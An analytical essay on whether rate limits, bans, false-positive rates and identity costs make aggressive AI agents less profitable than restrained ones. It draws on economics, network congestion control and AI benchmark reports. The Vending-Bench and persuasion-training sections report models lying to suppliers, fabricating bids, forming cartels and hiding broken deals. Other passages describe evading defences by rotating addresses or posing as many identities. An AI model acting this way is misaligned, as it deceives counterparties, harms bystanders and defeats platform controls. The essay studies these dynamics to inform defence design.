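# Do platform and counterparty defences make aggressive automated agents less effective?

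## Aggressive agents and the advantage claimed for them

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a language model, that acts on websites, accounts or people on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. A counterparty is whoever or whatever the agent deals with, such as a website, a seller, the reader of an email, the maintainer of a software project or another agent. Counterparties, and the platforms that carry the traffic, defend themselves against unwanted automated activity by slowing it down, filtering it, blocking it, banning the accounts behind it or declining to deal. These defences may cancel the advantage that a more aggressive agent seems to have. If they do, a principal who cares only about results still has reason to prefer a well-behaved agent. If they do not, good behaviour costs the principal money.

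Two agents might each be told to "find customers for our product", where the product is booking software for dentists. The first reads a dental association's public directory at a few pages a minute and skips the sections that the site's rules close to automated visitors. It picks out sixty practices without online booking, writes to each once under the company's real name, follows up a week later and drops anyone who declines. The second copies that directory and twenty more overnight, including the closed sections. It writes to 40,000 addresses and repeats the message every two days until somebody answers. When a directory blocks its connection, it returns through a different one, and it opens a dozen accounts on a professional network whose terms allow one per person. The instruction sets no limits, so neither agent has misread it.

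Aggressive and mild agents differ in volume, speed, persistence and regard for stated rules. Volume is the number of requests, messages or accounts. Speed is how close together they come. A small server may easily handle three thousand page views over a week but crash if they arrive within a minute. Persistence is what the agent does after a refusal, an error message or silence. Stated rules include a site's terms of service, its instructions to automated visitors, a "no sales enquiries" line on a contact page and the ordinary requirement not to lie. An agent can be aggressive in one respect and mild in the others. For example, a ticket-buying program may send only one request but time it to the millisecond.

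An aggressive agent pursues its goal with more volume, speed or persistence than ordinary diligence calls for, or by disregarding stated rules. A restrained agent pursues the same goal with ordinary diligence and within the rules. Ordinary diligence means roughly what a competent employee would do with the errand, which can include hard bargaining and a follow-up letter. A restrained agent is therefore still software, like the aggressive one, and need not be timid. A conduct-based defence, such as a limit on requests per minute, responds to what a visitor does and catches only the aggressive agent. A category-based defence, such as a block on all AI software, catches both agents because it responds to what the visitor is.

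### Why pushing harder might win

The simplest argument for the aggressive agent is arithmetic. Suppose the sixty careful messages win customers at a rate of 5 per cent, which makes three. If the 40,000 careless ones succeed at a fiftieth of that rate, they still bring in forty. In general, one more message pays for itself as long as p × v is greater than c, where p is the chance that it leads to a sale, v the value of the sale and c the cost of sending it. Software that writes its own letters drives c close to zero. With a sale worth $500 and a message costing one cent, the agent should keep writing until the chance of a sale falls below one in 50,000. (These figures are invented, but the shape of the result does not depend on them.)

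Speed matters most where the first comer takes everything, as with concert tickets or a mispriced flight. Persistence helps wherever one yes is enough and a refusal does no harm. The argument for being willing to break rules is more general, because an agent that will break a rule can also choose to keep it, and so has every option a restrained agent has, plus others. Those extra options cannot lower the best result it can get unless somebody responds to the breach.

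A further argument is that selection favours aggressive agents even if nobody wants one. The principal sees the forty customers and never meets the 39,960 people who got an unwanted letter. Operators, the companies that build or run agents, then improve and advertise their products based on such results. El and Zou (2025) argue in *Moloch's Bargain* that the public typically bears the harm from deceptive product claims and disinformation, while the organisation that deploys the system may answer for them only once a court finds it liable.

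### Simulated shopkeepers

The most detailed evidence on how agents behave when only money counts comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses. Backlund and Petersson built the first version of its best-known test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep doing a simple job consistently over a long period. They did not design it to study aggression, which affects what we can conclude from the scores.

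Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries run late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The agent is told that its bank balance at the end of the year is the sole measure of its performance. In a variant, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and may trade or cooperate, but each is scored separately. According to *Andon Labs*, a third-party summary page, the Arena instructions in the test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

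Some results seem to directly support the claim. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended its solo year with an average of just over $8,000, against just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, the same model organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a considerable markup when they were desperate for stock. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 struggled, mostly because it trusted its suppliers too much. Claude Opus 5 later set a record of $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that it fabricated supplier bids along the way. According to a count relayed by TechFeed, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements with its rivals in the Arena, against two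 for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was offered a lower price after lying to a supplier. The model was paying its existing supplier $1.35 per soda and had asked for a discount to $1.00 but failed to get it. It then told a competing supplier that its current price was $1.00, and the competitor matched it. Andon Labs counts such a statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it can draw on at that moment) or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

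The worst-behaved models are not among the top scorers, which suggests that misconduct of this sort did not drive the scores. The balances below come from solo runs only, while the conduct data cover both solo and Arena runs.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct according to Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods that nobody had charged it for; sold stock it had promised to pull |
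| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments as a matter of policy; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices in negotiations |

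Of the six models, both the most profitable and the least profitable are honest. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 competed in four Arena games, and Sol won three. Grok, which Andon Labs describes as misbehaving in more ways than the other two, came last with $7,930, just behind Opus 5.5 at $8,094.

Comparisons within one family of models favour the claim a little more. Claude Opus 4.7 fabricated quotes and ranks third on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard. Its successor, Opus 4.8, dropped most of this kind of misconduct except some price-fixing, and is not in the top ten. But *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* also offers another explanation. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 uses about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it has to compress its record of past events more than twice as often and may forget more. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5,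 but those earnings come from solo runs, where there are no rivals to form a cartel with. The gap is also smaller than the margin of $2,094 that Andon Labs attaches to Opus 5's own average.

Competence seems to separate the high scorers from the rest. Andon Labs finds that the top models keep up a steady rate of tool use all year and buy at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. A restrained agent can do all of that. An agent can also do badly because it lacks ordinary diligence. In November 2026 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press report, described a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that it was being tested. It ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. This was timidity rather than restraint, so the low ranking is not evidence that restraint hurts performance. A final balance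 alone cannot settle such questions. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a related benchmark, points out that end results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Other parties in the test can respond to an aggressive agent to some extent. Suppliers can refuse a discount, as one did with Opus 5.5, and rival agents can undercut an agent that cheats. But the only early ending that Andon Labs describes is bankruptcy, which happens when an agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten consecutive days. Its description doesn't mention a mail provider that filters the agent's email or a landlord who removes the machine after many ignored complaints. It lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the influences on sales, but not how the agent has treated its customers in the past. TechRepublic similarly points out that the test shows what a system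 does when oversight does not intervene.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou trained models to win and then measured what else had changed, rather than observing models that were already trained.

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with different personas, commented on both messages and picked the one they preferred. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the majority's choice, and a second, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Another model, gpt-4o, then checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation,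 populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

Training made the messages more successful in every pairing, though sometimes only slightly. After training with text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 5.9 percentage points more often than chance, and Qwen's social media posts 7.5 points more often. Harmful content also increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, and the share of Qwen's posts with disinformation from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. People also seemed to prefer the trained model's writing, choosing its version in 520 of 925 pairs of Llama's product descriptions (56.2 per cent).

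This is the best experimental support for the idea that competition leads to misconduct, but it is much weaker support for the idea that misconduct wins. Even if every additional misleading pitch from Llama had turned an even contest into a certain victory, the increase of 0.32 percentage points in such pitches would have added only 0.16 points to the win rate. The actual gain was 5.9 points. For Qwen's posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, the same calculation still explains at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points. Unless the checking model missed most of the deception, the bulk of the gain came from something else, perhaps livelier writing. Deception and success also did not always rise together. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 per cent under rejection fine-tuning while its win rate hardly changed, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell.

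The experiment also tests only one part of aggression as defined above. Each side sends one message, so volume, speed and persistence play no part, and only disregard of the stated rule against making things up can increase. The simulated customers have even less power than the suppliers in Vending-Bench, because they must prefer one of the two messages and cannot reject both or report the sender. El and Zou observe that US consumer protection law could treat the invented silicone as deceptive, but their simulation has no regulator.

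So neither test can show whether an aggressive agent does better when others can retaliate. A site can cut its connection, a mail provider can mark its email as spam, a marketplace can close its account, and a person or another agent can leave the negotiation. Whether these penalties reverse the advantage depends on how often they occur, how severe they are and whom else they affect.

### What the other side can see

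A counterparty can only penalize what it can recognize, and on the internet it has a handful of handles to go by.

A web request is the message that a browser or other program sends to a server to fetch a page or submit a form. Loading one page can take dozens of requests. Each request comes from an IP address, the number the server uses to send its reply to the right place. A whole office may share one address, and an operator with a modest budget can rent thousands. A request normally also includes a user-agent string, a line of text meant to identify the software, such as a version of Chrome or a particular crawler (a program that fetches pages in bulk). The sender can put anything in this line.

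An account ties activity to a login, and often to a phone number, a payment card and a history. The nearest equivalent in email is the sending domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. Mail providers can record how recipients treat messages from each domain.

These handles differ in identity cost, the money or time a penalized agent needs to return under a new one. A false user-agent string is free and a new IP address is cheap, but it takes far longer to replace an account with years of good reviews or a domain that people are used to getting wanted mail from.

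## When a penalty makes restraint the better strategy

Whether a defence makes aggression unprofitable depends heavily on how much an agent loses when penalised and how often the same penalty hits restrained agents. A defence can therefore stop most aggressive agents and still leave aggression profitable, or make it unprofitable while rarely stopping any. A small payoff model illustrates this with invented numbers, although economists have studied each of its parts for decades.

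Suppose an aggressive agent gains a from an errand when nothing goes wrong, and a restrained agent gains a smaller amount, r. The defence penalizes the aggressive agent with probability p and the restrained one with probability q. A penalty wipes out the gain and costs a further amount L, which could be a deposit, a paid-up account or access that other errands relied on. On average the aggressive agent earns (1 − p)a − pL and the restrained agent (1 − q)r − qL. Restraint therefore earns more when

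a − r < p(a + L) − q(r + L)

The left side is the advantage of aggression without any defences, and the right side is how much more the aggressive agent loses to the defence than the restrained one does.

Suppose an agent that isn't caught gains 10 by acting aggressively or 6 by showing restraint, and the defence wrongly catches 2 per cent of restrained agents. If a caught agent loses its gain and a further 20, restraint is the better strategy once the defence catches more than about 15 per cent of aggressive agents. If a caught agent loses only its gain, as when a filter drops a message and does nothing more, the defence must catch more than about 41 per cent, nearly three times as many, to have the same effect.

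### Probability and severity

This way of reasoning about penalties goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 1968). Becker assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility (its average value to them, weighting outcomes by probability) exceeds what they would get from using the same time and resources elsewhere. The expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment, p is the probability of conviction and U is the value the person puts on an income. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters, so doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the punishment. Raising the probability deters more than raising the punishment by the same proportion only for people who like risk. Becker cites estimates for seven American felonies in which probability usually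 had the larger effect, and infers that those offenders liked risk.

A principal who sends an agent on thousands of errands is probably close to indifferent, because wins and losses average out. In that case, Becker's analysis suggests saving money by catching few offenders and punishing them severely. Most counterparties cannot punish severely enough to do this. In the example, a defence that catches only 5 per cent of aggressive agents would need an L of about 121, twelve times what the aggressive agent stood to gain. A website can stop serving a visitor but cannot impose a fine. A court can, so even rare lawsuits might deter aggressive agents.

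Becker also points out that people commit fewer offences when legal activities pay better. In the model, that means raising r. If a site offered well-behaved agents a data feed that raised their gain from 6 to 8, the required detection rate would fall from 15 to about 9 per cent, with no change to the penalty.

### When both agents face the same risk

Some defences penalize aggressive and restrained agents equally often. A site that blocks all AI software by default comes close to this, provided its block works equally well on both. When p equals q, the difference between the two agents' earnings is (1 − p)(a − r). This gap shrinks as p rises but never changes sign, and it doesn't depend on L, so a harsher penalty does nothing to favour restraint.

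A penalty can even drive the wrong agent away. In the table, L remains 20 and an agent that does not participate is assumed to earn nothing.

| Chance of a penalty for either agent | Aggressive agent earns | Restrained agent earns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| 40% | −2.0 | −4.4 | 2.4 |

Between roughly 23 and 33 per cent, the restrained agent does better to give up, while the aggressive one still makes a profit. A site with such a defence might count the drop in automated traffic as a success, even though all the remaining automated traffic would be aggressive. Above 33 per cent, both agents stay away, which protects the site but gives no principal a reason to choose the restrained one.

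False positives do similar damage on a smaller scale. If the false-positive rate q rises from 2 to 10 per cent in the original example, p must exceed 22 per cent instead of 15. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe the general result in the economics of law enforcement, which is that convicting an innocent person undermines deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. A one-point rise in q, like a one-point fall in p, narrows the difference in payoff between behaving well and behaving badly.

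*Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2004) qualifies this result with the example of a speeding driver. If a speed camera sometimes misreads a lawful speed, drivers have less incentive to obey the limit. But if the police sometimes misread a number plate and fine the wrong person, a driver runs that risk whether he speeds or not, so his incentive is largely unchanged. Websites make the second kind of mistake when they block an IP address that a whole office shares. Colleagues who did nothing wrong lose access, but they would have lost it even if they had been aggressive, so the block harms them unfairly without directly rewarding aggression.

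Lando adds that people can respond to error by being more careful than the rules require. A driver who doubts a speed camera's accuracy may stay well below the limit. An agent that has to guess a site's threshold might likewise read pages far more slowly than the site would tolerate. The site's measured false-positive rate would then be very low, even though its defence had reduced the agent's gain.

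One remedy for false positives is to ignore weak evidence. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote the product listings. The platform could not check the claims and saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. Four penalty schemes, each either taken from the established literature or based on a simple flat rule, cost honest sellers between 4 and 9 per cent of their sales. The researchers' own scheme ignored complaints until they rose a little above the normal rate of mistaken ones, and it cost honest sellers nothing. Without that tolerance, it cost them 11 per cent.

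### When the agent wants to come back

So far each errand has stood alone. Many agents return to the same site or marketplace day after day, and a permanent ban then costs them all their future gains. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of gain in the next period. With d at 0.95, a restrained agent that gains 6 in every period, and that nobody bans by mistake, has prospects worth 6/(1 − 0.95), or 120. An aggressive agent gains 10 per period but faces a chance p each time that the platform bans it from the next period on. Its prospects are worth 10/(1 − 0.95(1 − p)). The restrained agent's are worth more when

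p > (a − r)(1 − d)/(rd)

which is about 3.5 per cent per period. The aggressive agent may last for nearly thirty periods on average, and it still loses by comparison. No separate fine is needed, because the lost future does the work of L.

Wrongful bans hardly matter for a single errand, but their effect accumulates in repeated dealings. If the platform wrongly bans 2 per cent of restrained agents per period, the value of restraint falls from 120 to about 87. The detection rate p must then reach almost 7 per cent before restraint is the better strategy, roughly double the rate needed without wrongful bans.

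The calculation also depends heavily on d, which reflects both the principal's impatience and the chance that they will use the site again. At a d of 0.5, the required detection rate is 67 per cent per period, and below 0.4 even certain detection is not enough to make restraint the better strategy. An agent told to buy tickets for one concert, on an account with no other use, loses almost nothing from a ban that begins the day after.

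A good reputation can also make misconduct more tempting, because customers entrust more to a well-regarded agent. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that earns a fee, f, on each unit of business it handles honestly but could instead seize a share, θ, of everything it holds and start again with a poor reputation. When reputation changes slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more attractive if θ is greater than f/(1 − d). Most of their simulations use a fee of 6 per cent and a seizable share of 70 per cent. At those values, a better reputation makes cheating less attractive if d is 0.95 but more attractive if d is 0.9. The simple model above leaves out this effect because it holds the gain from aggression constant, so it fits an agent that scrapes pages or sends email better than one that handles other people's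 money.

### The price of a new name

A permanent ban applies only to the banned identity. If the agent can return at once under a new account or address at a cost of c, aggression costs it pc per period on average, and restraint is the better strategy only when c exceeds (a − r)/p. At the detection rate of 3.5 per cent that was just sufficient when the agent could not return, c must exceed about 114 units, which is the discounted value of all the future gains that the ban was supposed to take away. A higher detection rate lowers this threshold. If the platform catches half of the aggressive agents each period, a cost of 8 units is enough. If a new identity costs less than 4 units, the extra gain from a single period of aggression, no detection rate is high enough. A rented IP address would usually cost less than that.

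Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study what communities do about this. In their model, members of a large population are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do well by cooperating but each does better by exploiting a cooperative partner. After every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see each name's record. If players cannot change names, a simple rule sustains almost complete cooperation: cooperate with newcomers and with players who followed the rule in the previous round, and punish those who did not. The rule fails if players can change names at will, because a player can exploit a partner and return in the next round as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

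Communities therefore end up distrusting newcomers. They cannot tell a real newcomer from an old offender under a new name, and if they welcomed both, offenders could start again without penalty. In the solution that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players exploit newcomers some of the time and newcomers put up with it. Players do not want to go through this again, so the dues discourage them from changing names. Friedman and Resnick mention that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, while new buyers may have to wait until their cheques clear.

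In the model, if a tenth of the players leave each round, this arrangement leaves average payoffs about 5 per cent below those of full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people make occasional mistakes. A more lenient rule would be to suspect newcomers only after somebody has misbehaved, but in a large enough population somebody always has, so newcomers would still be suspected. Some of the poor treatment a restrained agent meets in its first weeks on a platform is therefore a response to what other agents did before it arrived.

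An entry fee would make the dues explicit and would spare newcomers the exploitation. It works well if players don't differ in how much they value money or membership. If some are wealthier than others, a fee large enough to stop the wealthy from misbehaving and paying again to re-enter also keeps poorer players out. The same problem arises when some players gain more from taking part, so a fee might exclude a hobbyist's agent but barely deter a commercial scraper.

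Friction can have the same effect as a fee. Hill and Shaw, in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, examined 136 wikis that began to require an account for editing. Low-quality contributions fell, but high-quality contributions fell by much more, and some of that loss came from people who already had accounts. The contributors were human volunteers with no commercial reason to persist, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the study does show that restrained participants can be the ones who leave when a new identity becomes harder to get.

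Reputation systems for AI agents often deliberately make it cheap to create an identity. A proposed standard called ERC-8004 lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and lets other agents post feedback about it. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, reports a median fee for posting a feedback record of $0.055 on the Ethereum blockchain and $0.0042 on BNB Chain, so a hundred favourable reviews would cost $5.50 or $0.42 respectively. Having to rebuild a long record discourages an agent from starting again under a new identity only if building one takes real customers and time, so a platform that accepts purchased reviews loses that deterrent.

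### Which aggressive agents survive

The model treats p as fixed, but some aggressive agents are harder to catch than others, and operators can make theirs harder to catch. Suppose a clumsy aggressive agent has a 50 per cent chance of a penalty and an evasive one only 3 per cent. If L is 20, the clumsy agent loses an average of 5 units per errand, while the restrained agent earns about 5.5 and the evasive agent 9.1. Evasion is then worthwhile if it costs less than about 3.6 units per errand. The clumsy agents disappear from the market, while the evasive ones keep their customers and gain new ones. The defence has reduced aggression, but its detection rate has fallen because the aggressive agents that remain are the hardest to catch.

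How much harm these survivors do depends on how they evade the defence. An agent that spreads the same flood of requests over a thousand addresses is as much of a burden as before, but if it has to send fewer requests to escape notice, the defence has reduced the harm. The marketplace simulation by Yang and colleagues illustrates the second case. They calculated that a perfectly rational dishonest seller, lying only as much as the platform tolerates, would mislead about 2 per cent of buyers. Language models that were told to try this could not judge the limit. Between 47 and 77 per cent of the claims they added were false, and their ratings collapsed, but they still misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well judge the limit better. In this setting that would help buyers, because a seller has to lie much less to evade the penalty. However,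 the amount that even a rational seller can lie without being penalised grows without limit as the complaint rate of cheated customers approaches that of satisfied ones, which is the case of p equal to q again.

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) derives a similar condition for a different kind of detector. It considers people who may use a language model for their writing and face a penalty if a detector flags the text. The paper proves that the detector never increases anyone's use of the model if disguising the text is impossible or becomes less worthwhile the more heavily a person has used the model. The proof does not rule out an increase if the heaviest users find disguise the most worthwhile. By analogy, a defence is much more dependable if the most aggressive agents find it hardest to hide than if their profits pay for the best disguises.

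### Whose loss it is

A penalty changes an agent's conduct only if it affects whoever decides that conduct. That could be the principal, who writes the instruction and picks the product, or the operator, who trains and configures the agent. Within a single errand, it is the model. Gatta and colleagues note that a person who controls an agent with a disposable identity may hardly notice when the agent loses it.

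Sharing an identity can also weaken the penalty. Suppose a hundred principals use agents that reach a site through the same operator's account. If a ban on the account means a loss of 20 units for each principal, one who turns aggressive still bears his own loss in full. But if the ban causes a single loss of 20 units, which the operator spreads evenly over its customers' bills, he pays only a fifth of a unit. Restraint is then the better strategy for him only if p exceeds about 40 per cent, almost the same threshold as if L were zero. The operator still faces the whole loss, so it has good reason to restrain him, provided it can see which customer caused the trouble.

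*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that answers for it. Platforms might require this link to prevent one party from posing as many, and it would make existing laws easier to apply. The paper also warns that privacy may weigh against revealing who is behind an agent and that binding will not suit every use. Friedman and Resnick describe a compromise in which a trusted intermediary issues each person a single pseudonym per community. The intermediary signs the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign the outside of a sealed envelope and have carbon paper copy the signature onto the document inside. A community that deals only with holders of such pseudonyms can permanently ban an offender without learning their name.

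A penalty may not change an agent's behaviour unless the model is prompted to consider what caused it. In the marketplace simulation, lower ratings and lost sales on their own barely changed how often the selling agents lied. Lying fell sharply only when the software followed a drop in the rating with a short note prompting the model to reconsider whatever might have caused it. The note did not mention honesty. In the version that kept the note in the model's memory, the share of invented claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. An agent that never learns why its messages go unanswered may just send more of them. Its operator might eventually notice the poor results and change the design, but that takes longer than one errand.

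### Four quantities to look for

The effect of any particular defence therefore depends on its detection rate, its false-positive rate, the size of the loss and the identity cost. None of them is easy to observe. Companies that sell or run defences can count the requests they block, but to calculate a detection rate they also need the number of aggressive requests that got through undetected. Appeals reveal some false positives, but not those where the user gave up without appealing. The size of the loss depends on what else the agent used the account or address for, and on whether another site would serve it just as well.

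An agent's loss from a ban is limited by its identity cost, the price of an equally good replacement account. If a ban destroys an account worth 20 units but the agent can replace it for 1, the agent loses only 1. In the one-errand example, the detection rate needed to make restraint the better strategy would then rise from 15 to about 38 per cent.

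## Rate limits and charges for excess use

A rate limit caps the number of requests that a visitor may make in a given time. It is a conduct-based defence, because the server only has to count requests. In the payoff model, it works mainly by reducing a − r, the advantage of aggression. An agent gains nothing from requests above the cap, whether or not the site punishes it.

### Token buckets, refusals and lockouts

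Many servers count requests with a method called the token bucket. The server keeps a counter, the bucket, for each visitor and starts it at its maximum, say 20 tokens. (These are unrelated to the units of text that language models process.) Each request uses one token, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. The server also adds tokens at a steady rate, say two a second, up to the maximum. A visitor can therefore send up to 20 requests at once, the size of the bucket, but over the long run can average no more than the refill rate of two a second.

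In one minute, a visitor can use the 20 initial tokens and 120 new ones, so the server answers at most 140 requests. An agent that sends 50 requests a second empties the bucket in under half a second and receives 140 answers to its 3,000 requests over the minute. An agent that sends two a second receives 120 answers and no refusals. The faster agent's 20 extra answers are a gain of 17 per cent over a minute, but less than 0.3 per cent over an hour. A token bucket does little against an agent that can finish its task in the first half-second, such as buying the last concert tickets.

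A server usually refuses excess requests with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests". It can add a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait or the time at which to return. A restrained agent can then work right up to the limit without guessing the site's threshold. Without this header, a well-behaved program uses exponential back-off. It waits one second after the first refusal and doubles the wait after each further one, usually up to some ceiling. It also adds a small random delay, so that programs refused at the same moment don't all return at once. Without a ceiling, ten refusals in a row lead to about 17 minutes of waiting. An agent that kept sending 50 requests a second would make about 51,000 attempts in that time.

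A refusal does the aggressive agent little harm, because sending another request takes almost no effort. A lockout adds a real loss, L in the payoff model. Suppose the site shuts out any visitor for an hour after ten refusals within a minute. The agent sending 50 requests a second gets 21 answers before its tenth refusal, which comes after about 0.6 seconds, and then nothing more that hour. The agent sending two a second gets 7,200 answers in an hour. The faster agent would now get more answers by slowing down to the limit.

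Lockouts also make false positives more harmful. If ten colleagues share an IP address and each makes 16 requests in a minute, the server refuses at least 20 of their 160 requests. All ten then lose access for an hour, although none of them did anything unusual.

The limit also depends on the server recognizing the visitor. If the server keeps one bucket per IP address, the aggressive agent can spread its 3,000 requests evenly over 50 addresses. Each address then sends one request a second, half the refill rate, so all 3,000 pass without triggering a lockout. The agent could do the same with 22 addresses if it also used up the initial tokens. A site can instead count requests by account or by fingerprint, the technical traits of a visitor's software. Mail providers apply sending limits to accounts and domains.

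Companies that sell access to language models also set such limits for agents built on them. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude API (the interface other software uses to reach the model) described a token bucket with continuous refill. Customers who exceeded a limit received a 429 reply with a Retry-After time, and a sudden rise in usage could also lead to refusals. The limits applied to the whole customer organization and rose as it bought more credit, so adding a second login did not raise them, and a new organization started with a low limit. According to OpenAI's documentation from the same period, failed requests also counted towards the limit. Under that rule, the faster agent in the example above would get about 20 answers until it slowed down. These limits protect the model provider's capacity but do not protect the websites that the agents visit.

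### Greedy senders in computer networks

Network engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Most computers send data over the internet using a set of rules called TCP. A TCP sender treats lost packets (small units of data) as a sign of congestion and at least halves the amount it has in transit. Otherwise it increases that amount by at most one packet per round trip. The software that does this runs on the sender's machine, so a sender can replace it with software that sends data more aggressively.

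*Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1999) simulated three TCP streams sharing a link with a fourth stream that ignored losses. When the routers served packets in order of arrival, the fourth stream took a larger share of the link the faster it sent, while the TCP streams slowed down. When the routers served the four streams in turn, the fourth stream got about a quarter of the link however fast it sent, so it had no advantage over the others but suffered no penalty either.

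Floyd and Fall preferred to keep simple queues and have routers restrict the worst offenders during congestion. One of their tests compares a stream's speed with the highest speed that a TCP sender could reach under the same conditions, which is about

1.22 × S/(T√ℓ) bytes per second

where S is the packet size in bytes, T the round-trip time in seconds and ℓ the share of packets lost. With packets of 1,500 bytes, a round trip of a tenth of a second and a loss of 1 per cent, the ceiling is about 184,000 bytes per second. If losses rise to 4 per cent, it falls by half. A router rarely knows the true round-trip time, so it has to assume a short one and misses many offenders.

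Another test measures how a sender reacts to lost packets. If losses rise more than fourfold and the stream still runs at 90 per cent or more of its earlier speed, the router treats it as unresponsive and restricts it until it responds to higher losses by slowing to half the speed it had when the restriction began. A router could also drop extra packets on purpose to see whether the sender slows down. Similarly, a website could refuse a few requests and watch what an agent does next. Floyd and Fall noticed that a sender could get around the test by starting much too fast, so that it could slow down when tested and still keep more than its share.

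When a stream doesn't slow down during network congestion, a router could limit it to the same speed as the others, or to a lower speed. The lower limit gives senders a real reason to slow down, but it does more harm when the router has misjudged a stream that was already doing so.

In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker asked whether a network could work well if every sender were selfish. His model has a single switch that handles an average of one packet per unit of time. Packets arrive at random, and each sender chooses its own average rate. Senders want to send more and to have fewer packets waiting. They adjust their rates until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no sender can do better by changing only its own rate.

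If the switch serves packets in order of arrival, a sender with rate x has an average of x/(1 − X) packets waiting, where X is the total rate of all senders, so any sender that raises its rate lengthens everyone's queue. Shenker's alternative, Fair Share, gives top priority to all of the slowest sender's packets and to an equal rate of packets from each other sender. Anything the others send beyond that gets lower priority. If the slowest of n senders has rate x, it has an average of x/(1 − nx) packets waiting, however much the others send.

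The table applies these formulas to a restrained sender with a rate of 0.1 and an aggressive one that raises its rate from 0.6 to 0.8.

| Rule and aggressive sender's rate | Restrained sender's queue | Aggressive sender's queue |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival, 0.6 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Order of arrival, 0.8 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| Fair Share, 0.6 | 0.13 | 2.21 |
| Fair Share, 0.8 | 0.13 | 8.88 |

When the switch serves packets in order of arrival, the aggressive sender's extra traffic triples the restrained sender's queue. Under Fair Share, the aggressive sender bears the whole delay.

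Shenker proved that under Fair Share there is always exactly one equilibrium, and that a sender who has chosen its best rate never prefers another sender's combination of rate and queue. He also proved that a sender does as well by simple trial and error as by any more sophisticated strategy. The rules he considered never leave the switch idle while packets are waiting and never let one sender benefit from another's extra traffic. Among them, only Fair Share guarantees any of these three properties. No rule in that class, including Fair Share, guarantees the best possible result for the group. The proofs cover a single switch, and Shenker left networks of several switches largely unexplored.

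Fair Share also requires the switch to identify which packets belong to which sender. Suppose the aggressive sender, with a rate of 0.6, poses as six senders with a rate of 0.1 each. The switch then treats the traffic as coming from seven equal senders, each with 0.33 packets waiting. The restrained sender had the same number waiting when the switch served packets in order of arrival, so the six false identities remove the whole benefit of Fair Share.

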